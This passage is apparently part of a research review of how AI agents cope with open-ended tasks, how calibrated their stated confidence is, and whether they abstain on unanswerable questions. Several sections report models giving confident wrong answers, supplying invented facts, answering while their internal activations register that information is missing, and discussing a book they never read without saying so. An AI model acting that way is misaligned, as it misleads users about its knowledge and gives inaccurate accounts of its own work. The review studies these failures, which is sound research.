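METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that AI agents (models that can act, for instance by running commands on a computer) can complete. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To test how much the time horizon depends on tasks being tidy, METR gave each task one point for every feature it had from a list of 16 that make real work messy. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes four of them: a mistake can't be undone, every attempt uses up something scarce, it's hard to tell whether your own action caused a result, and it's hard to measure whether you have succeeded.

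Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks would predict. Success fell about eight percentage points further below that prediction for each extra feature of messiness (a slope of −0.081, quoted in *The length of horizons*). Messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained (an R² of 0.251). Because this analysis allows for length, it comes closer than most evidence to the fair comparison needed for the second statement. But only some of the 16 features are forms of openness, while others, such as having to act in real time, just make tasks harder.

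None of the tasks was very messy, either. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and the highest was 8, whereas METR would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. If the slope continued that far, agents would do very badly at research papers, but tasks that stop at 8 can't test this. METR has only about 230 tasks in all, ranging from one second to over 20 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length therefore strongly influence the result.

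Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have given more prominence to the messier half of its tasks, where no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. That complaint about publicity is reasonable, but the success rate is a weaker measure of openness than the slope, because it makes no allowance for task length and comes from the models of early 2025. METR also found that models were improving at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so at that time they lagged on messy tasks but were still getting better at them.

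When METR tested issues from one of its own software projects, the project's maintainers finished them 5 to 18 times faster than capable outsiders did. The models' results fitted the usual pattern only when METR measured task length by the outsiders' times, according to *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*. The outsiders had ordinary human judgement and were still much slower, so some of what looks like a model's poor judgement in an unfamiliar project is probably a lack of context that would affect any newcomer.

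In another experiment, reported in its *Research Update* (2025), METR changed only the test of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed some of the submissions and found none that a project could accept as it stood. The code often did its main job, but it included too few tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written.

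The people and the tests judged the same work, so neither length nor missing facts can explain the difference. The people applied a stricter standard that covered more, and one serious fault in any category failed a submission. Maintainers also send back plenty of human work, so it would help to know how many first attempts by competent programmers would have passed. The score of zero means little because the experiment used only 18 tasks and a model from early 2025. But the experiment shows that a score from automatic tests can overstate how useful the work is.

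The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with the work a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. About eight months later, in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%.) Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The newer agents also ran with better supporting software, so the rise isn't due to the models alone.

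We can learn little about openness from the gap between 16% here and 97.6% on FrontierMath. The projects take a professional 25 hours on average, and many involve design or video rather than text. Each is also self-contained, with a brief and whatever files the freelancer received, so they are less open than they sound, though nobody can fully write down what counts as good enough.

Task length alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. METR estimated that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. METR also found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their time horizon. Extending the same curve to longer tasks gives a success rate of about 35% at 25 hours, but Opus 4.6 scored 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index. The comparison is rough because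 METR's tasks are mostly software and most of the Index's projects aren't. Strict judging and the models' lack of practice at visual work could account for the rest of the shortfall, even if openness had no effect.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and goals by pressing buttons and seeing what happens. Ordinary people can solve all of the games, but the best model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. At the time, this looked like strong evidence for the second statement.

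By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and sends its moves back. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it grows too long.

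GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which puzzled OpenAI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see which buttons it had pressed, with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, compared with an estimated 48% for the average human tester. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra are consistent with it. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard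 harness.

The 62.7% is the right figure for measuring progress because the earlier scores also came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. But the 99.9% may be more informative about whether a model can discover unstated rules. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and a model that can't is at a disadvantage unrelated to unstated rules. ARC Prize, however, thinks that a truly general system should cope with the standard harness too.

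Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the median player in a group of about 500 members of the public on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more trial and error than people even when they succeeded. In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in each game and the order to move them in. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols.

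This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the second statement. The best models can now succeed without being told the rules, at least in short games. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. They resemble Eleusis, the card game with a secret rule, and contain nothing beyond what is on the screen. A dispatcher also needs to work out unstated rules, but can't find out whether the bridge is open by repeatedly sending the van over it.

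### Karpathy's explanation

Andrej Karpathy thinks progress on a task depends mainly on whether a computer can check the result. Models improve quickly where they can be trained with verifiable rewards, and more slowly where they can't, as in much writing and consulting. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes his rule that the more verifiable a job is, "the more amenable it is to automation". Users report both failures and progress, and both are real. Karpathy says many people judge AI by free or outdated products, such as a voice mode that fumbles simple questions, while others use the best paid models for programming and see enormous progress.

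Open-ended tasks often lack an automatic check, but a task can have one feature without the other. ARC-AGI-3 hides the rules of its games, but software scores the play, and the best result rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. In the Remote Labor Index, agents get a client's brief but people have to judge the work, and the best agents still fail five projects out of six. METR's experiment, which marked the same code in two ways, also fits this pattern. If openness alone caused the difficulty, the games should have been harder than the freelance projects. These comparisons favour Karpathy's view, although the freelance projects are also much longer than the games.

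Other results fit Karpathy's explanation less well. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in eight months, although the index has no automatic marking. One possible reply is that the projects contain many parts that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs or a file opens. But models have also failed at the Alice problem and the GLOBEBENCH tasks, which a computer can mark. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with verifiable rewards and still gave erratic answers about Alice's friends. Automatic checking makes it possible for a model to practise a task, but someone still has to set up the practice, and Dziri's results suggest that what the model learns may not carry over to a similar kind of problem.

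The two explanations also imply different remedies. If the main obstacle is the lack of a check, better marking should remove it. The Decoder mentions rumours in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would make this kind of training work in every field, but reports that nothing concrete had come of them. If openness is an obstacle in its own right, better marking will solve only part of the problem. For example, a company could build a simulated city, close roads at random and score every delivery plan automatically. Its model would probably become good at dealing with closed roads, but the simulator would contain only the kinds of trouble its designers had thought of.

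Forecasting world events and running a shop are useful test cases because both are open in several ways but eventually produce a number that a computer can check, either the forecast's score or the shop's profit.

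## Confidence in one's own answers

A mistake like Grok 4.6's over the hidden number in GLOBEBENCH would do less harm in a real permissions system if the model gave the number with a stated confidence of only 40%, because somebody could then check it. The third statement, that models don't know what they don't know, is partly about this ability to judge how likely an answer is to be right, which is a separate skill from noticing that a question has no answer.

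### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, and four of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other five, and two of those are right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, you group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its group. In the quiz, the gap is 10 percentage points for the answers at 90% and 20 points for those at 60%. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is 15 points, or 0.15.

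The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over individual answers, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, while a right answer at 60% adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. For ten answers, with four right and one wrong at 90% and two right and three wrong at 60%, the total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

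The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right. If the chance of being right is *q* and the model reports *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second is the same whatever the model reports, and is largest when *q* is 50%.

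If the model gave the same ten answers but stated 60% every time, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are right. But like Model X in the earlier example, it would lack discrimination, the ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The quiz has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. With the original percentages, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. With 60% for every answer, all the pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

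| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five answers, 40% for five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

In the last row, someone who has seen the results has lowered every 90% to 80% and every 60% to 40%. This makes the calibration perfect without changing the model. But if a model gives 60% for every answer, relabelling cannot help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than poor discrimination, as long as new questions resemble the earlier ones.

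Papers use these terms differently. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for instance, uses "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination. A model with a low ECE can still make a few highly overconfident errors. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* reports that models with similar ECEs can differ greatly in how useful their confidence is, because some make such errors. These errors are the main concern for someone who acts without checking whenever a model's stated confidence is 99%.

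### Three ways to read a model's confidence

On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can measure a model's confidence in "B" by looking up the probability it gave to "B" as the next token. This works less well for free text because one answer can have many wordings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which split the probability of a single answer. Reasoning models have also usually settled on an answer in the text before their final answer, so the final answer's tokens may get a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was shaky.

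Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the replies agree. If 14 out of 20 replies are the same, the confidence is 70%. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* that agreement gave the best calibration on science questions, while the models' own statements of confidence were biased. But twenty replies take twenty times as much computation as one, and it is hard to judge whether two long replies agree.

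The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a percentage, which works even with chatbots whose makers keep token probabilities private. However, the percentage is also generated text, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the request. Models also tend to use only a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reduces this problem by weighting the digits by their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that calibration improved by up to 26% when the prompt presented the model's answer as the user's. This change didn't affect whether the answer was right, so some of the original confidence can't have come from the evidence for it.

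None of these methods reliably catches a mistake that a model makes every time. GPT-4, for example, almost never solved one version of the problem about Alice's sisters. If nearly all of its attempts produced the same wrong number, their agreement would suggest near-certainty, the token probabilities would be high, and the model would probably state a high confidence percentage if asked. Repeating the question shows only whether the answers vary. Detecting a consistent mistake takes an outside check, such as a calculation, a reference book or a person who knows the answer. A different language model is a weaker check, because it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

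### What later training does to confidence

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, over a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

The error measure in basic training, −ln *p*, is a proper scoring rule, so training a network to predict text pushes it to give each possible next token its true probability. Further training on human judgements aims instead to produce replies that people prefer, and needn't preserve this calibration. The Anthropic team found that models with this further training looked miscalibrated.

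Adjusting the temperature made them fairly well calibrated again on several tests. This raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With *T* = 2, for example, options at 99% and 1% become 91% and 9%. The adjustment can't change which option ranks highest. Its success suggests that the later training had mostly distorted the scale of the model's confidence and left much of the underlying information in place.

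### Scores on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench in July 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that no model could have trained on them, and put them to 15 models three times each. A model had to choose one of four answers and state a probability from 0 to 100. Fifty questions were physical puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Fifty were calculations, and fifty asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The other fifty concerned facts that a model had no means of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. One volunteer also answered everything, with internet access and a minute per question.

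The last column of the table is the Brier score each would have got by stating its own average accuracy, *q*, every time. That score is *q*(1 − *q*) by the formula above.

| | Right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for always stating average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
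| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three Brier scores are too close to rank, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's varied by about 0.012 between runs. But Gemini's score depended more on answering correctly than the other two did. Its stated confidence improved its score by 0.040 over giving the same percentage for every answer, compared with 0.079 for Opus 4.6 and 0.103 for the volunteer. The volunteer knew the least of the three but was best at telling right answers from wrong ones, though this is only one person's result. Flash-Lite would have scored much better by giving 55% every time.

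Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but the comparison is unfair to the models. The guesser scores well because it correctly expects to be wrong most of the time. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.24, which is worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that models' rankings can change once the comparison accounts for accuracy.

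On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave their confidence as 25% and were right more often than that. They treated their answers as guesses about a missing fact and were, if anything, underconfident. This counts against the strongest form of the third statement. However, these questions make it easy to notice that a fact is missing. The colour of a kiosk in Madrid is obviously hard to know from a distance, whereas a blank allergy field on a hospital chart is easy to read as "none".

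### Humanity's Last Exam

Models are much worse calibrated on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The organisers considered a short-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam uses a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. On the ten quiz answers, this variant would give 16 points instead of 15.

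When the exam came out in early 2025, the models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. That April, Han (2025) noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two models had much lower errors than their predecessors. Progress since then has been uneven. According to Scale Labs, GPT-5.4 Pro answered 44.3% correctly with an error of 38, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 36.2% with an error of 47, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46.4% with an error of 51. By the autumn of 2026, the leading model reached 54.8% with an error of 39, and the runner-up reached 46.5% with an error of 20, the lowest on the list.

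Calibration error fell from 80 partly because models answered more questions correctly. A model that gives 100% confidence in every answer has a calibration error equal to the percentage of questions it gets wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro that would be 54, only slightly above its actual error of 51. The gap was wider for GPT-5.4 Pro, with an actual error of 38 compared with 56, and widest for the runner-up, with 20 compared with 54.

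Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score on ConfidenceBench. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. This preregistered study, whose researchers fixed their plan before collecting data, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but clearly underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also seen in people.

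The way the exam's organisers chose the questions probably makes this worse, because keeping only questions that models get wrong selects many where the obvious reasoning leads to a wrong answer. A well-calibrated person could also look overconfident on a quiz made up entirely of trick questions. Errors in the answer key add to the effect, because they cause confident, correct answers to be marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong, and the exam's own team partially replicated the finding.

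A calibration score describes a model together with a set of questions. The same model can be underconfident on one set and overconfident on another, so neither score necessarily applies on a delivery round or in a hospital ward.

### Choosing whether to answer

Users rarely ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so they usually see only whether it gives an answer or admits that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, without access to a search engine, on 6,000 difficult factual questions from 42 fields. The models were told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstaining counts as zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%.

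In November 2025, only three models scored above zero. The table covers the test from that month on, with later results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for April 2026, the company's standings for September, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test from October. Some figures are calculated from the published ones. The fifth column shows what the company calls the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully right.

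| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| October 2026, revised | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| October 2026, revised | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

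The best score rose from 5 in November to 44 in September, when GPT-6 Astra was just ahead of Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 scored better than Claude 4.1 Opus because it answered more questions correctly, not because it was more likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the right answer. In those cases, Opus gave a wrong answer about half the time, while Fable did so nearly three-quarters of the time. Declining may have been harder for Fable, since the questions it still failed presumably had more plausible wrong answers.

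Gemini 4 Carbon's result shows that this habit isn't built into language models. It gave fewer right answers than Fable on the revised test but took the lead because it made so few mistakes. Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, either because it lacked the knowledge or because it didn't give answers that would have been right. A user who can look things up might still prefer Argon.

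### Unfamiliar subjects and longer work

These tests are bounded tasks because every question is written in advance and has a known answer. A model that is well calibrated on them may not be well calibrated in open-ended situations.

A model's confidence estimates may become less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. In an older experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, before it answered a trivia question, whether it would get the answer right. When they tested it on arithmetic, story completion and computer code, it could still separate questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but its percentages were poorly calibrated. For example, it might be right more often on questions it rated at 90% than on those it rated at 60%, but not right 90% of the time.

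Relabelling could fix that, as it did for the quiz, but only for someone with a record of the model's results in the new field. A hospital that has used a model for a year may have such a record, but a shopkeeper facing a new kind of competitor doesn't. The experiment tested only one kind of shift, and its model was small by current standards, so today's models may cope better. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) set a harder test, using 300 prediction-market questions about events after the models' training data ended.

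On a long task, an agent that honestly reports how sure it is of its latest step can still mislead its user about whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, is 99% sure of each, and is perfectly calibrated. If its errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the task will succeed about 37% of the time.

It is also unclear whether more reasoning makes a model's confidence more reliable. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, which splits long replies into small units and checks each one, reports that reasoning raised accuracy but made confidence scores less reliable for ranking correct units above incorrect ones. Both findings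 could be true, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

On the morning the bridge was closed, a model could have been 99% sure that the shortest round was 16 km and been right, with a Brier score of 0.0001. But the dispatcher needed to know how likely the van was to arrive on time, which depended on the closure, and the question didn't mention it. Kadavath and colleagues came a little closer to testing this when they replaced one of the options in their multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration.

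## Noticing that a question cannot be answered as asked

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) uses a word problem to show what happens when a question loses a key fact. Julie is preparing a speech that must last between 30 and 45 minutes, and the ideal rate is 150 words a minute. How many words should she write? Any number from 4,500 to 6,750 will do. Without the speaking rate, the question has no definite answer, because a fast speaker can say thousands more words in that time than a slow one.

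Noticing that a question cannot be answered as asked is different from having low confidence in an answer. A pupil who multiplies 150 by 45 in her head may doubt the result, but a right answer exists, and she can express her doubt as a percentage. If a question asks how many words Julie says in 45 minutes but doesn't give her speaking rate, a model may silently assume 150 words a minute, a common rate, multiply correctly and state 99% confidence. A good reply would ask how fast Julie speaks, or answer for 150 words a minute and say that the rate is an assumption.

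### Twenty sets of questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Most of the datasets already existed, and the researchers made three more by deleting the background from mathematics and science questions. In one question, a dog owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned.

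The benchmark covers six reasons to abstain. A question may lack a fact it depends on, as with the dog, or not make clear what the user wants. It may rest on a false premise, call for a personal judgement as if it were a fact, or be about something that has changed since the model was trained. The last reason is that nobody knows the answer.

Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", adding a caveat, giving a partial answer or noting what is missing. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A model that always abstained would score 100%, so the researchers also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so they concentrated on recall.

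The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several from the open Llama and Qwen families. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer, but close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing patient details. Model size made almost no difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights abstained about as well as the 8-billion version.

More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. Models that solved more arithmetic problems abstained more often when a problem lacked facts needed to solve it. But on questions about current facts, the more accurate models abstained less often when the answer had changed since their training. This is a harsh test, because a model can suspect that a fact is out of date but can't tell from the question that it has changed.

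The researchers tested Tülu 3, an open model whose makers released a copy after each stage of training, to find out which stage affects abstention. Learning from example replies and then from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing facts. Training with verifiable rewards then reduced abstention.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them, and did worse even in mathematics and science. Both had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so their habit of always finishing with an answer may come from those examples rather than directly from a reward. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of problems and less often on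 another. More reasoning had mixed effects for o1.

The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. Telling models when not to answer made them abstain more often without many more needless abstentions, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026) points out that it divides questions into only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. A hard problem with an answer the model can't find is classed as answerable, so if the model honestly replies "I don't know", the benchmark counts that as a needless abstention.

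### The hallucination tax

Song and colleagues tested the effect of verifiable rewards by training four small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In the standard training, a right answer earned one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earned nothing. Afterwards, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. Song and colleagues call this drop in refusals the hallucination tax.

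They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these from competition problems by deleting a fact or making it vague, adding an impossible condition, changing the question to one about something the problem never introduced, or removing the question. The table shows the results on the word problems, which people had written, and on MATH-500, a set of ordinary answerable problems.

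| Model | Refused, standard training | Refused, 10% unanswerable | MATH-500, standard training | MATH-500, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

The smallest model hardly changed, although it did learn to refuse when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy fell more on some other tests. On 40 competition problems, it fell by 3 to 10 percentage points. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from 36% to 25%.

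The mixed training also made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuse 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after standard training. Song and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model may instead have learned to refuse most factual questions. Some of the training examples were also faulty. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable.

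### Results from 2026

Newer models still answer many questions that they shouldn't. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested open and commercial models, which solved most of the complete problems but abstained on only 19% to 41% of those with missing information.

An online lesson, *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), describes a May 2026 study in which Handler, Bedi and Shah removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions and gave the questions to five leading models. The models chose one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so most often. Instructions that stressed safety reduced the average from roughly 70% to 48%. Exam takers are expected to pick the best option available, so some of the models' choices may reflect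 that convention. But a doctor with a shortlist of diagnoses would want to be told if the right one was missing.

Models have improved at rejecting nonsense. BullshitBench consists of 100 questions that sound technical but make no sense, in fields such as law, medicine and physics. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that every model before the autumn of 2025 accepted the nonsense at least half the time, and that Anthropic's newer models then began to challenge it more than 70% of the time. Arena, a site that compares language models, concludes from results for over 80 models that developers can train this ability, which doesn't come automatically with size or reasoning.

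One of the three models that graded the replies was itself a Claude model, which may have favoured Claude's replies. A model that challenged every question would also get a perfect score, because the set contains no sensible questions. Even if Claude's lead is real, it doesn't seem to carry over to the medical exam, where a model from the same family chose wrong options more often than its rivals. The two results come from different Claude versions, but they suggest that spotting an absurd question and noticing that a list lacks the right answer are partly separate skills.

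In an informal test in August 2026, a tester told GPT-5.6 Sol that he was reading *Doctor Fry*, a 1977 biography of an English headmaster, and asked what it made of the author's description of Fry's cricket. The book had a print run of 2,000 and has apparently never been digitised. At every reasoning setting, the model's reply judged the description without mentioning that the model had no access to the text. When the tester added a request for humility, only the reply at low reasoning effort acknowledged this, while the others mostly softened their wording. The test put one question to one family of models, and anyone who owns the book could answer it. But a user would struggle to spot the failure, because the replies included real facts about Fry from the internet.

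### Reading the model's activations

We cannot tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's outputs whether it failed to detect that it lacked the book or detected this and answered anyway. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities in smaller, open models by examining their internal computations.

As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from these activations. Researchers train the probe, without changing the language model, by using questions they have already labelled answerable or unanswerable to find a weight for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a rating between 0 and 1. Suppose there were just two activations, with weights of 2 and −1. Activations of 0.9 and 0.2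 would give a sum of 1.6 and a rating of 0.83, so the probe would label the question unanswerable. Activations of 0.1 and 0.8 would give a sum of −0.6 and a rating of 0.35, so the probe would label the question answerable.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using Song and colleagues' altered problems. By the end of a model's reasoning, most of the probes correctly classified over 80% of the problems as answerable or unanswerable, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems, even though they were prompted to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

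The models failed either by reasoning in circles until they ran out of space or by supplying the missing fact themselves. When the researchers interrupted the circular reasoning and demanded an answer, the models correctly abstained in more than half of the cases. One model that supplied a missing fact included a $9.99 handling charge when calculating the saving on an appliance, though the altered problem didn't mention one. The altered problems were based on published ones, so the model may have remembered the figure instead of inventing it. Tests made by altering published problems may therefore partly measure whether a model can ignore what it has memorised.

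In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) studied five models with 2 to 14 billion weights and found that their confidence in an answer barely predicted whether the question was answerable. The hardest cases were questions from Reddit users who hadn't realised that their premise was false. A probe ranked a random false-premise question above a random sound one 69% to 77% of the time, whereas asking the model whether the premise was false did little better than chance. Wagner concludes that "the model represents a problem it will not report".

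That conclusion goes further than the figures support. A probe that is right 70% of the time has found a weak signal, and asking Llama-3.1-8B directly scored 0.65 on the same scale, not far below the range for the probes. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, while the model was given only the question. The probe may be detecting something other than answerability. On another of Wagner's datasets, a program that used only which words a question contained scored 0.87. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the related worry that a probe for unanswerable questions might instead be detecting how plausible they sound.

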